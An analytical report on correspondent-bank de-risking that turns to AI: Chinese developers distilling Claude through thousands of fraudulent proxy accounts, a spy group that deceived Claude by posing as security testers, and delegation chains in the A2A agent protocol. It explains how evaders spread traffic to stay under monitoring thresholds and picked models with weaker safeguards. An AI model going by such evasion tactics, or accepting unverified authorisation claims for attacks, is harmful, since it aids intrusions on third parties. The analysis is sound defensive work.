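Active correspondents are counted country by country, as Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) explain in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a *BIS Quarterly Review* article. If a country's banks send payments to three banks in the United States, the country has three active correspondents there, however many of its own banks use them. If ten savings banks share one New York correspondent and nine of them lose their accounts, the count stays the same. The count also gives equal weight to a correspondent that handles one payment a year and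 one that handles a million, so some of the decline may be the loss of links that hardly anyone used.

| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011 to 2022 | Change for payments in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% |
| Rest of Europe | −34% | −41% |
| Asia | −30% | −39% |
| North America | −19% | −19% |

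Adding up CPMI's figures for 22 smaller regions gives about 187,000 active correspondents in 2011 and 125,000 in 2022, a fall of 33%. These totals far exceed the roughly 11,000 institutions that use SWIFT because a bank is counted once for every pair of countries it serves. *Engineering resilience* (2026), from the trade publication Trade Treasury Payments, puts the global fall at about a quarter. That is smaller than the fall in every region except North America, so it probably uses a different count.

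Rice and colleagues found that the number and value of payments kept growing from 2011 to 2018, while the number of correspondents fell by 20%. According to CPMI, the value of payments grew by about another 5% in 2019, and their number by 4%.

The yearly series ended with the 2022 figures, once CPMI had met its commitment to other regulators. Trade Treasury Payments reports that the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025 and that payments are increasingly concentrated in a few large clearing banks.

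### Why an honest respondent can lose its account

Suppose a respondent's account earns a correspondent $100,000 a year and costs $60,000 a year to check and monitor. The correspondent fears that the account could one day lead to a $500 million penalty, and puts the chance at 0.1% a year:

$100,000 − $60,000 = $40,000 profit before any penalty

0.1% × $500,000,000 = $500,000 expected penalty

$40,000 − $500,000 = −$460,000

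The correspondent does better by closing even an honest respondent's account, because it cannot be sure the respondent is honest. Imagine 100 such respondents, of which 99 are honest and one launders money and has a 10% chance each year of bringing on the penalty. The average chance is 0.1%. A correspondent that knew which one was the launderer would close that account and earn $3.96 million a year from the others. If it doesn't know, it would earn $4 million a year by keeping all 100 but lose an expected $50 million, so it closes them all.

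Better checks could save the honest 99, but only if they cost less than about $39,600 per account, the point at which they would use up the whole profit. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites an estimate by a bank in Britain that enhanced checks could add between £7,000 and £20,000 to the cost of an account that would otherwise cost at most £2,400. At those prices the checks would be worthwhile if they reliably found the launderer, but Danske's Estonian branch got past U.S. Bank 3's checks with a few false answers on a form.

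The 0.1% figure is invented and almost certainly too high. At that rate, a correspondent with 1,000 respondents would expect an average of one $500 million penalty a year, and not even the banks with the worst records have paid that often. The account breaks even if the chance of a penalty is 0.008% a year, or one in 12,500. At 0.001%, the expected penalty is $5,000 a year and the account is comfortably profitable. No bank has enough experience of such penalties to tell 0.1% from 0.001%, so it has to guess whether the account is worth keeping.

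In 2014 bankers had reason to expect large penalties. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs before its penalty of nearly $9 billion. However, the largest penalties went to banks that had altered payment messages or neglected their monitoring. Prosecutors treated U.S. Bank 3, which Danske had deceived, as a victim. But a correspondent can't be certain that an examiner will consider it careful.

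The correspondent bank could also keep the account and charge more. To cover the expected penalty in the example, it would need $560,000 a year, which is $47 a payment for a regional bank that sends 12,000 payments a year and $1,120 for a savings bank that sends 500. The regional bank might pay, but the savings bank would lose all its customers at that price.

### Weighing the causes

Surveys differ on why banks ended correspondent relationships. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, about 40% of banks cited a change in business strategy as a reason, Rice and colleagues report. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the checks or for other economic reasons, and 22% cited compliance or reputation. In an earlier World Bank survey of large international banks, by contrast, more than 60% cited the cost of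 customer due diligence, according to Collin and colleagues.

These surveys can't establish why banks closed the accounts. A bank that closes an account because compliance checks cost more than the account earns in fees could choose any of these reasons, and bankers who want lighter rules have an incentive to blame the rules.

Rice and colleagues compared countries to see which characteristics were associated with a large loss of correspondents between 2012 and 2018. The average country in their sample lost 24% of its correspondents over that period.

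| Characteristic of the country | How its loss compared with other countries' |
|---|---|
| FATF repeatedly named it as high-risk | 20 to 25 percentage points larger |
| It is an offshore financial centre | 11 points larger, though the effect disappeared once they allowed for corruption and weak controls |
| It scores 20 points worse on an index of perceived corruption | About 4% larger |
| Its economy grew faster | Smaller |
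| It spent longer under US sanctions | Not clearly different |
| It is richer or has a larger market | Hardly different |

The result for sanctions is surprising, but some of the sanctioned countries were also on FATF's list, so the comparison could not separate the two effects well. The study also found little evidence that bank mergers explained the decline.

Weak controls help explain which countries lost the most correspondents, but not why almost every country lost some. By 2022 Finland had lost 49% of its correspondents and Sweden 43%, according to CPMI, and neither is poor or on a FATF list. Low profits and expensive checks are the most likely reasons banks cut relationships so widely.

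The timing suggests that penalties mattered too. The number of active correspondents in Africa fell by 0.5% in 2012 and 1.5% in 2013, then by 3.2% in 2014, the year of the BNP Paribas penalty, and by 5.8% in 2016. Other regions followed a similar pattern. But much else changed for banks in those years. Correspondents also weigh the risk of penalties together with the higher cost of the checks that followed them, and the timing alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

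### What happened to exporters

Borchert and colleagues studied firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They asked local banks about lost correspondents and located those banks' branches. They compared exporters near the affected branches with similar exporters in places where no bank had yet lost a correspondent. Exports fell near the affected branches, and firms made up only part of the loss by selling more at home.

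IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by two of the researchers, describes the team's later work, which compared the affected banks' clients with similar clients of other banks. Soon after a bank lost a correspondent, its clients were 5.2 percentage points less likely to keep exporting. Four years later the gap was 19.8 points, and their export revenues were 57% lower than those of similar firms.

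Small and young firms suffered most, because they found it hard to switch banks. Clients of banks that had few correspondents to begin with were also among the hardest hit. The forthcoming *Review of Financial Studies* version of *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that some firms closed altogether.

The researchers accounted for the capital and lending of local banks, and found that exports in the affected places had not been growing more slowly before the banks lost their correspondents. These findings make it less likely that the banks lost their correspondents because they were badly run and that their clients would have struggled anyway, though a bank may have problems that neither test detects.

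Exporters elsewhere in the country did not make up for the lost exports. In the 2023 version, firms in unaffected places were slightly less likely to export if many others in their industry were affected, perhaps because they supplied each other. The column also reports a rougher comparison across 17 countries in emerging Europe. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, in countries that lost many correspondents than in those that lost few or none.

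Some of the trade that disappears when banks become stricter may have been a cover for crime. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny used the dates of FATF's country evaluations to measure the effect of stronger rules. Trade between two countries fell by 4%, mainly in categories that launderers can easily use, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. The evaluations led to 37% more detected cases of money laundering but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. Closing accounts differs from strengthening rules, however, because a Hungarian exporter whose bank loses its correspondent suffers whether or not anyone suspects the firm of wrongdoing.

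### Payments to countries on FATF's list

FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix the problems, and FATF imposes no restrictions on their payments. The black list is for countries that fail to cooperate.

Collin and colleagues tested whether a FATF listing alone reduces payments. SWIFT gave them the number of customer payments between every pair of countries for each month from January 2004 to August 2014. FATF announces its decisions only three times a year, so the exact month of a listing has little to do with events in the country. The researchers compared each country's payments while it was listed with its payments at other times, allowing for worldwide changes and the country's own trend. Listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change consistently.

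Payments to listed countries fell more when they came from countries with weaker controls. The researchers had expected banks in the United States and other strictly regulated countries to pull back most, but they found no drop in US payments. Banks in countries with weaker controls may have no cheap way to check a customer in a listed country, so they refuse the payment.

A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), measured flows of money instead of messages. It found that grey-listing reduced the banking and investment money flowing into a country by 1.3% to 2.6% of its quarterly output. For a country that produces $4 billion a year, that is $13 million to $26 million each quarter. Only 40% to 70% of the loss came back after FATF removed the country from the list. The researchers think the rest did not return because rebuilding a correspondent relationship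 takes time and money.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, repeated earlier calculations that had shown listed countries losing foreign bank funding. The effect disappeared when they added more complete data. Funding and payments can move separately, since a country can receive fewer small payments while its large loans from foreign banks continue. The evidence for a drop in payments is fairly good, but it comes mostly from one dataset that ends in 2014.

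### The Pacific islands

Banks in the Pacific islands had few correspondents to start with. According to CPMI, banks in the average Melanesian country exchanged payments directly with 59 other countries in 2011 and 29 in 2022. For dollar payments, the number of active correspondents fell by 76% in Melanesia and by 66% in Polynesia, which includes Samoa and Tonga. Banks across all the islands of Micronesia were sending payments to only 23 correspondents in total in 2022.

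CPMI publishes two counts for individual countries, and they sometimes differ widely. Belize, in Central America, is included here for comparison.

| Country | Fall in active correspondents, 2011 to 2022 | Fall on CPMI's other count | Change in number of payments | Change in value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 66% | 34% | +43% | +61% |
| Vanuatu | 65% | 59% | +38% | +14% |
| Solomon Islands | 57% | 37% | +30% | +641% |
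| Papua New Guinea | 56% | 35% | +126% | −26% |
| Belize | 54% | 46% | −27% | −30% |

Fiji lost between a third and two-thirds of its correspondents, depending on the count, but it sent and received more payments than before, so the closures did not cut it off. In Belize, payments fell along with the number of correspondents. These figures can't show whether the closures did harm there or correspondents left because there was less business.

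Countries rarely lose all access to cross-border payments. Rice and colleagues used records of deposits between banks to work out which of 214 countries and territories could pay each other in 2018. At least 14% of the pairs had a direct link, another 74% could pay through one other country, and 6% needed two. Eight places could not receive payments even that way, and four Pacific islands could not send them. The records miss some links between smaller countries, so actual access may be a little better.

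Indirect payments can be expensive. If a worker in Auckland sends $300 home every month and an extra bank in the chain deducts $10 each time, the worker's family loses $120 a year, or 3.3% of the money. The United Nations wants the total cost of sending money home to average less than 3%. A money transfer company can spread the fee across many customers by combining their payments into one, as long as it keeps its own bank account. Rice and colleagues found that remittance costs fell in most countries between 2012 and 2018, but generally by less where more correspondents had left. In every country where costs rose, the number of correspondents had fallen.

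A Pacific country may now depend on one or two correspondents, so one foreign bank's decision about its own costs can interrupt the country's trade, tourism and aid. CPMI's *New correspondent banking data* (2019) reports that 15 countries and territories had fewer than 20 relationships in 2018, and most were small island territories. The slower decline of 2024 and 2025 is good news for these places, but the public figures stop in 2022, too early to show whether any of the islands has regained a correspondent.

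### Whether closures push banks into nesting

A bank that loses its last dollar account has to use another bank's account or stop making dollar payments. The obvious choice is to nest, as ABLV did. It is hard to tell how many other banks have done the same, because CPMI cannot identify chains of payments in its data.

The overall figures fit the theory, though they do not prove it. Suppose the savings bank has its own New York account and sends 500 payments a year in US dollars. SWIFT carries 500 messages from the island to the United States. Then the New York bank closes the account, and the savings bank starts sending its payments through the regional bank. Each payment now needs one message from the island to the regional bank and another from there to New York, which makes 1,000 messages. The world's payments appear to have grown, although the savings bank still sends only 500. Rice and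 colleagues accept that longer chains may explain part of the growth in payments since 2011, but world trade could explain it too.

Collin and colleagues looked for detours directly. If banks in listed countries were sending their payments through Turkey, for example, then Turkey should send more payments to the United States and similar countries as FATF lists more of Turkey's partners. This pattern appeared for some groups of countries but disappeared when the researchers controlled for each country's own trend. They also found no robust sign of detours for payments going to listed countries. The test was weak because they could see only one leg of each payment's route and could not follow individual payments.

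A banker quoted in Global Trade Review's *The new iron curtain* said that some banks in Central Asia and the Caucasus had no major American or European correspondent for dollars before 2022 and got dollars "through a Russian bank". That access has since ended, so the sanctions on Russia also hurt these nested banks, which were not the target. Yet the number of active dollar correspondents serving Central Asia rose by 18% in 2022, according to CPMI. Some of the banks may have found direct accounts, or the region may have begun to handle trade that used to go through Russia.

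CPMI reported in 2016 that correspondents were also cutting back on nested business. Banks that lose their correspondent accounts therefore want nested accounts just as these are becoming harder to get. Some banks will fail to find one, and their customers may turn to cash or cryptocurrency, which correspondents cannot see.

When nesting replaces a direct account, the New York bank can no longer question the savings bank directly, though an honest regional bank may partly make up for this with better checks of its own. So closures may well make payments harder to trace, but there is no good estimate of how often this happens.

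### What might keep accounts open

Regulators first tried to reassure the banks. In 2016, FATF and the US authorities said that correspondents did not need to check their respondents' customers. The closures continued, and in Latin America and the Caribbean they accelerated. According to CPMI, the number of active correspondents there fell by 4.5% in 2015 and by between 5.3% and 8.6% in each year from 2017 to 2022. The decline might have been worse without the statements.

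The calculation above suggests why. A statement would make the account worth keeping only if it convinced the correspondent that the chance of a penalty was less than a twelfth of what it had feared. Guidance that leaves examiners free to object later is unlikely to do that. A promise not to penalise a bank that has carried out a specific set of checks would be more convincing, but criminals could also exploit it.

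Governments could pay some of the cost of checking accounts in small markets. Suppose an account earns $30,000 a year, costs $60,000 to check and carries almost no risk of a penalty. A subsidy of $40,000 would keep it open, which is cheap if an island would otherwise lose dollar payments. But in the earlier example, the correspondent would still expect to lose $400,000 even if the government paid the whole $60,000. The government could also promise to cover any penalty, but then taxpayers would pay for the correspondent's mistakes, and the correspondent would have less reason to avoid them.

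Before offering a subsidy, a government has to find out whether the correspondent is leaving over costs or over fear. If costs are the problem, small banks could also share an account through a regional bank, though this would add more nesting. The column in IPP Media recommends wider use of company identifiers, a central database where correspondents could verify a respondent's customers, and government-backed trade finance for exporters in the meantime. The finance would help those whose banks can no longer offer letters of credit, but it would not bring back the correspondent.

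Better supervision in the respondent's country addresses the cause of the problem. Countries that FATF repeatedly named as high-risk lost far more correspondents than others, so a country probably benefits a great deal from staying off the list. It benefits less from getting off later, if Lagarda and Verastegui are right that much of the money doesn't return. But stricter enforcement has a drawback. Stebunovs (2025), in *Clean Money, High Costs?*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, found that money laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

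The European Union has adopted a modest remedy. From July 2027, Article 36(2) of Regulation 2024/1624 will require a bank to document its decision when it ends a cross-border correspondent relationship for reasons related to its anti-money-laundering policy. A manager who has to write down the objections to a particular respondent may notice that they concern only its country. Supervisors could also use the records to question why a bank has closed all its correspondent accounts for banks in the Pacific.

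A bank can easily avoid the duty by attributing the closure to low profits, which will often be at least partly true. The article does not require the bank to share its reasons with the respondent, so the respondent may never learn what it would have to fix. The next correspondent does not see the record either. When U.S. Bank 1 left Danske's Estonian branch, a written explanation in its files would not have helped U.S. Bank 3.

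## AI providers that could not see who was using their models

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refuses customers in China and Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. This had much the same effect as closing a whole country's correspondent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese AI developers reached Claude through resellers instead. Every request still came from an account, but its holder was often not the party that wanted the answer.

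### Copying a model by asking it questions

The developers wanted Claude's answers for distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong AI model and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal. But Anthropic and its American competitor OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones.

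Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and some of them describe the practice openly. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

The campaigns that Anthropic describes are far larger. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is one request and its answer.) In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026),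 from September, covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
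| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is about five times the figure Anthropic gave the senators. The two periods only partly overlap, so the traffic may have grown very fast, or Anthropic may have traced more of it to Alibaba later.

### Who was behind the accounts

Most of the developers used proxy services that resell access to American models. Chinese users call these services "transfer stations". A proxy service forwards its clients' requests through thousands of accounts that it has opened under false names or taken over from real customers. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated clients. Anthropic could see the name and payment card on each account, but not which client had sent each request.

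The stolen accounts have no close counterpart in the banking cases. If a thief uses a real company's access key, Anthropic's file on that company may be accurate, and a better identity check when the account was opened would not have helped.

Moonshot's conduct comes closest to nesting. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi model. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Both Moonshot and the proxy service therefore stood between Anthropic and the person asking the question. Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

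Anthropic learned a lot about these unknown users because a request to an AI model contains the work itself. One of Moonshot's customers, probably someone connected with the Chinese army, submitted camera footage of a person under surveillance and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency, including live passwords for a government database. A payment message gives a New York bank the boatyard's name and the sum, but no details of the boatyard's orders.

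The customers had no say in this. They had chosen Moonshot or DeepSeek, but an American company they had never dealt with was reading their documents. Xiaomi's chain could include another party, because many of its users came through routing services, which pass requests to whichever AI model the user picks. Xiaomi saved their sessions and later replayed them to Claude, along with names and email addresses.

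MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered American models but none of MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect other people's exchanges with those models. SenseTime, the seventh developer, bought such exchanges from data vendors. It could therefore train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself, and no check on Claude's users would have stopped it.

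### How Anthropic noticed

Few of the requests looked suspicious by themselves. In its February account, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which any business might send. It stood out because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of it. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests with coordinated timing.

Linking the accounts to a particular developer required other evidence. Technical data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign matched its published plans for new products, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems.

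The volume alone was a strong signal in Alibaba's case. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 requests per account per day

That is one every 100 seconds, day and night. No person works like that, although a company's software might. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than expected for their type.

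Alibaba could have hidden better by spreading the same traffic across 100,000 accounts. Each account would then have made 30 requests a day, like an ordinary user's. If an account that can pass an identity check costs $100, this would raise the total cost from $350,000 to $10 million. Identity checks can therefore be useful even when criminals can beat them, because they make it expensive to stay below the monitoring software's thresholds.

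This works only against large campaigns. The Shanghai researchers' 5,000 answers equal about two and a half minutes of Alibaba's peak traffic, and a team could collect that many slowly without standing out. Anthropic found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

Closing accounts had the same weakness as in the ABLV case. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group, and some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. If it suspects resale or use from a country it does not serve, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that do not provide it. Anthropic does not report how many honest customers its systems have stopped by mistake, so their accuracy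 is hard to judge.

A developer can also move to another provider. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model, which had strong safeguards against hacking requests, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud platforms and routing services to compare what they see. Such comparisons would also have helped a bank in U.S. Bank 3's position.

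The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful for training. The problem is that a customer who gets a slightly worse answer does not know it, and so cannot correct a mistaken suspicion. When a correspondent bank doubts a payment, it asks about it or refuses it, so the respondent at least knows that something is wrong. If a developer in Moonshot's position is forwarding its customers' requests, the altered answers also go to people who have copied nothing and may rely on them.

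### The Chinese replies

In their advisory of 8 September 2026, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. The next day, China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions.

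China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) added that the advisory contained no evidence. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials had said in talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but had made no concrete commitments.

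Distillation is a common technique that the American agencies accept as legitimate, but this defence does not address the complaint about false names and stolen accounts. A company using a standard technique would need thousands of them only to get around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers and its rules on competing models.

The Chinese side has a better point about evidence. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and outsiders cannot examine the account data behind its claims. The advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. This may only be careless drafting, and it does not affect Anthropic's own findings, which are much more specific.

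People also disagree about how much the copying mattered. The agencies consider it the core of these companies' development strategy, and the US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The numbers of exchanges can't settle this, because they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the copying.

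### A spy group that posed as security testers

In the copying cases, the false information was mostly in the account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes customers who also lied to the model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

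Companies pay security firms to attack their systems, so the same task can be a crime or a legitimate service, depending on whether the target has agreed to it. The operators' claim was Claude's only evidence that the targets had agreed. Anthropic could see the operators' accounts and requests, but it did not know at first that a spy group was behind them. The scale and persistence of the group's activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems, and Anthropic then banned the accounts and warned affected organisations.

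Danske's Estonian branch had lied to U.S. Bank 3 in a similar way, but U.S. Bank 3 could have sent someone to Tallinn to check on the branch. A model can read only what the customer has written and whatever else the provider lets it look up, and a customer can be persuasive without being honest.

The target could have exposed the lie at once, because an organisation knows whether it has hired anyone to test its systems. Before allowing the riskiest work, a provider could ask a security firm to name its client and then confirm the job with that client. This would be a much better check than a statement in the conversation, though it would slow down honest testers, and some clients would not want an AI company to know they were looking for weaknesses.

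Anthropic did not publish technical traces that would let outsiders test its claim about the Chinese state. The lesson about false credentials doesn't depend on that claim, since a criminal gang could have told Claude the same story.

### The proposal to make cloud companies answer for resellers

Cloud companies had this problem before AI models became popular. Suppose a hospital traces an attack to a server in Virginia. The American cloud company that owns the server learns of the attack only from the hospital, after the damage is done. It finds that a reseller abroad is renting the server, along with 2,000 others. Only the reseller knows which of its customers used that server, and by the time it replies, the attacker has moved to another server.

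According to an executive order of January 2021, foreign resellers made it easier for hackers to use American servers undetected. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. The rule would require American cloud companies to find out which customers were foreign, verify the identities of those customers and their real owners, and keep records of how they paid and which internet addresses they connected from. Each company would also have to certify its procedures to the department every year.

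The reseller clause would also require a cloud company to ensure that each foreign reseller had its own written programme for identifying customers and followed it. The department could demand a copy of the programme. If a cloud company learned that a reseller was neglecting its checks and had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

This is stricter than the rule on nested shell banks, which usually lets a correspondent rely on a certificate. The cloud company would have the reseller's procedures and a deadline for acting on bad news. But it would not have to check the reseller's customers itself, and a written programme doesn't prove that the reseller's staff follow it. A shell company like the one MiniMax allegedly set up could also write a good programme.

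Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the checks would be costly and would drive foreign customers to competitors outside the United States. They also warned that serious hackers would use stolen identities, and that companies would have to question their American customers too, just to find out who was foreign. Anthropic's experience supports the point about stolen identities, but also shows why it is not decisive: a developer that needs thousands of accounts has to pay for every false identity.

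The more serious objection is that the rule could drive customers away from American cloud companies. An honest foreign business may choose a local cloud company to avoid handing over its owners' details, and a hacker can go wherever the checks are weakest. The United States would then be less able to see what hackers were doing. Similar rules in other countries would reduce the problem, but the department could not impose them.

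The proposal also would probably not have applied to a company that only sells answers from a finished AI model, because it covered computing services on which customers can run software they choose. Anthropic's proxy services would have fallen outside it. A separate clause would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help hackers.

The department took comments until 29 April 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the clause on AI training, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks. A year after the comment period closed, the department had not issued a final rule, and American cloud companies were deciding for themselves how much to ask their resellers.

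## What an AI agent can learn about where a task came from

Anthropic could at least tell which account had sent each request. An AI agent that takes a task from another company's agent also has to work out who sent it, and what it can learn depends largely on the format of the messages the two agents exchange. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a widely supported format that Google started and later gave to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP among the protocol's supporters. A2A has no equivalent of the banks' travel rule, so a message doesn't have to name the person who started the task.

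### How one agent hands a task to another

Suppose a chemist at a university needs two litres of a solvent that suppliers may sell only to licensed laboratories. The order passes through a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents that handle a task before someone carries it out:

1. The chemist tells an assistant to order two litres for the lab and spend no more than $200.
2. The assistant hires a purchasing agent, which belongs to a company that buys laboratory supplies.
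3. The purchasing agent asks a chemical supplier's agent to ship the solvent.

The chemist is the principal, the person the agents act for. Like the New York bank in the boatyard example, the supplier's agent deals only with the last party in the chain.

The purchasing agent can find the supplier through its Agent Card, a file in which a company describes its own agent. Under the A2A specification, the card must include the agent's name, its skills and the addresses where it takes requests. The company's name is optional, and so is a digital signature, which would show who published the card and that nobody had changed it since.

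The card helps the purchasing agent judge the supplier, but it does much less for the supplier. Only agents that accept requests have to publish a card, so the chemist's assistant may not have one. The purchasing agent has one, because the assistant hired it through A2A, but its order does not have to mention the card. (Some companies also offer to certify agents, under the name "know your agent".)

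After receiving the order, the supplier's agent can open a task, a numbered record whose status the purchasing agent can check. The purchasing agent does not see how the supplier's agent does the work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, A2A assumes that neither agent has access to the other's tools, memory, model or plan.

This lets companies connect agents that run on different software, and it lets the purchasing company keep its prices and other customers private. But the supplier's agent also has no right to read the conversation in which the assistant explained what the chemist wanted.

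### What the supplier's agent receives

| What arrives | In this order | What it shows about the chemist |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | The purchasing agent's access key | Nothing |
| The sender's role | "User" | Nothing |
| Task and context numbers | Two numbers that the supplier's agent normally creates itself | Nothing |
| The text | "Ship two litres of the solvent to the university's chemistry building" | Whatever the purchasing agent wrote |
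| Metadata, an optional space for extra information | Perhaps the lab's licence number | Whatever the purchasing agent wrote |
| An address for progress reports, if the sender wants them | A web address at the purchasing company | Nothing |

A2A assigns the role "user" to every message from the side that places the request, even if the sender is a program acting for another program. The role therefore does not mean that a person wrote the message.

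According to guidance from the A2A project, the identity of the user or the sender belongs in the credential sent with a message, not in the message itself. The credential is sent in the same way as a website login, and the supplier's agent must check it on every request. A simple access key identifies only the purchasing agent. No standard field in the message or the task identifies anyone further up the chain.

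Task numbers do not identify where a task came from either. The agent that receives a request creates the number, and the sender cannot choose it, so the chemist's order has one number at the purchasing company and another at the supplier. A2A does not require anything that links the two. If the solvent turned up in the wrong hands, an investigator with the supplier's records would have to ask the purchasing company which of its customers had placed the order, and then ask the company that runs the assistant the same question.

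The purchasing agent can write the chemist's name in the text or the metadata, and companies can standardize this with an A2A extension. But the supplier would then be relying on the purchasing agent, which could leave out the name or invent one, just as the New York banks relied on what Lloyds put in its messages.

### Tokens that name one caller and tokens that record several

Some credentials carry more information than a simple key. One example is an access token, a temporary pass that a program attaches to its requests. Most agents that use tokens get them through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Once the person agrees, an authorisation server issues the token. A typical token contains its subject (the person or program whose authority it represents), a list of permissions and an expiry time. The server signs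 it so that the recipient can detect any change.

An agent that wants to pass work on can use token exchange, a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Its number is RFC 8693. In the chemist's case it could work like this:

1. The purchasing agent sends an authorisation server the token that it got from the assistant, along with one that identifies the purchasing agent itself.
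2. The server decides whether the purchasing agent may act for the chemist.
3. The server issues a new token for the purchasing agent to use at the supplier.

The purchasing agent could also skip the exchange and use a token of its own. What the supplier's agent learns depends on which token it gets:

| | The purchasing agent's own token | Token exchange, impersonation | Token exchange, delegation |
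|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Purchasing agent | Chemist | Chemist |
| Current actor | Not recorded | Not recorded | Purchasing agent |
| Earlier actor | Not recorded | Not recorded | Assistant |
| How the order looks | The purchasing company wants the solvent | The chemist is ordering in person | The purchasing agent is ordering for the chemist, after the assistant handed over the task |

An impersonation token can be more misleading than the purchasing agent's own token, even though it contains the chemist's true name. If the assistant misunderstood the request, the mistake would appear in the records as the chemist's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that agents' actions are often indistinguishable from their users' and recommends delegation instead.

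A delegation token gives the supplier's agent the whole chain, but RFC 8693 restricts how the agent may use it. When deciding whether to accept a request, the agent must consider only the current actor and the token's main entries, such as the subject and permissions. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors are "informational only". The supplier's agent can therefore refuse the order because of the chemist or the purchasing agent, but not because of the assistant, whose name it can keep for its records.

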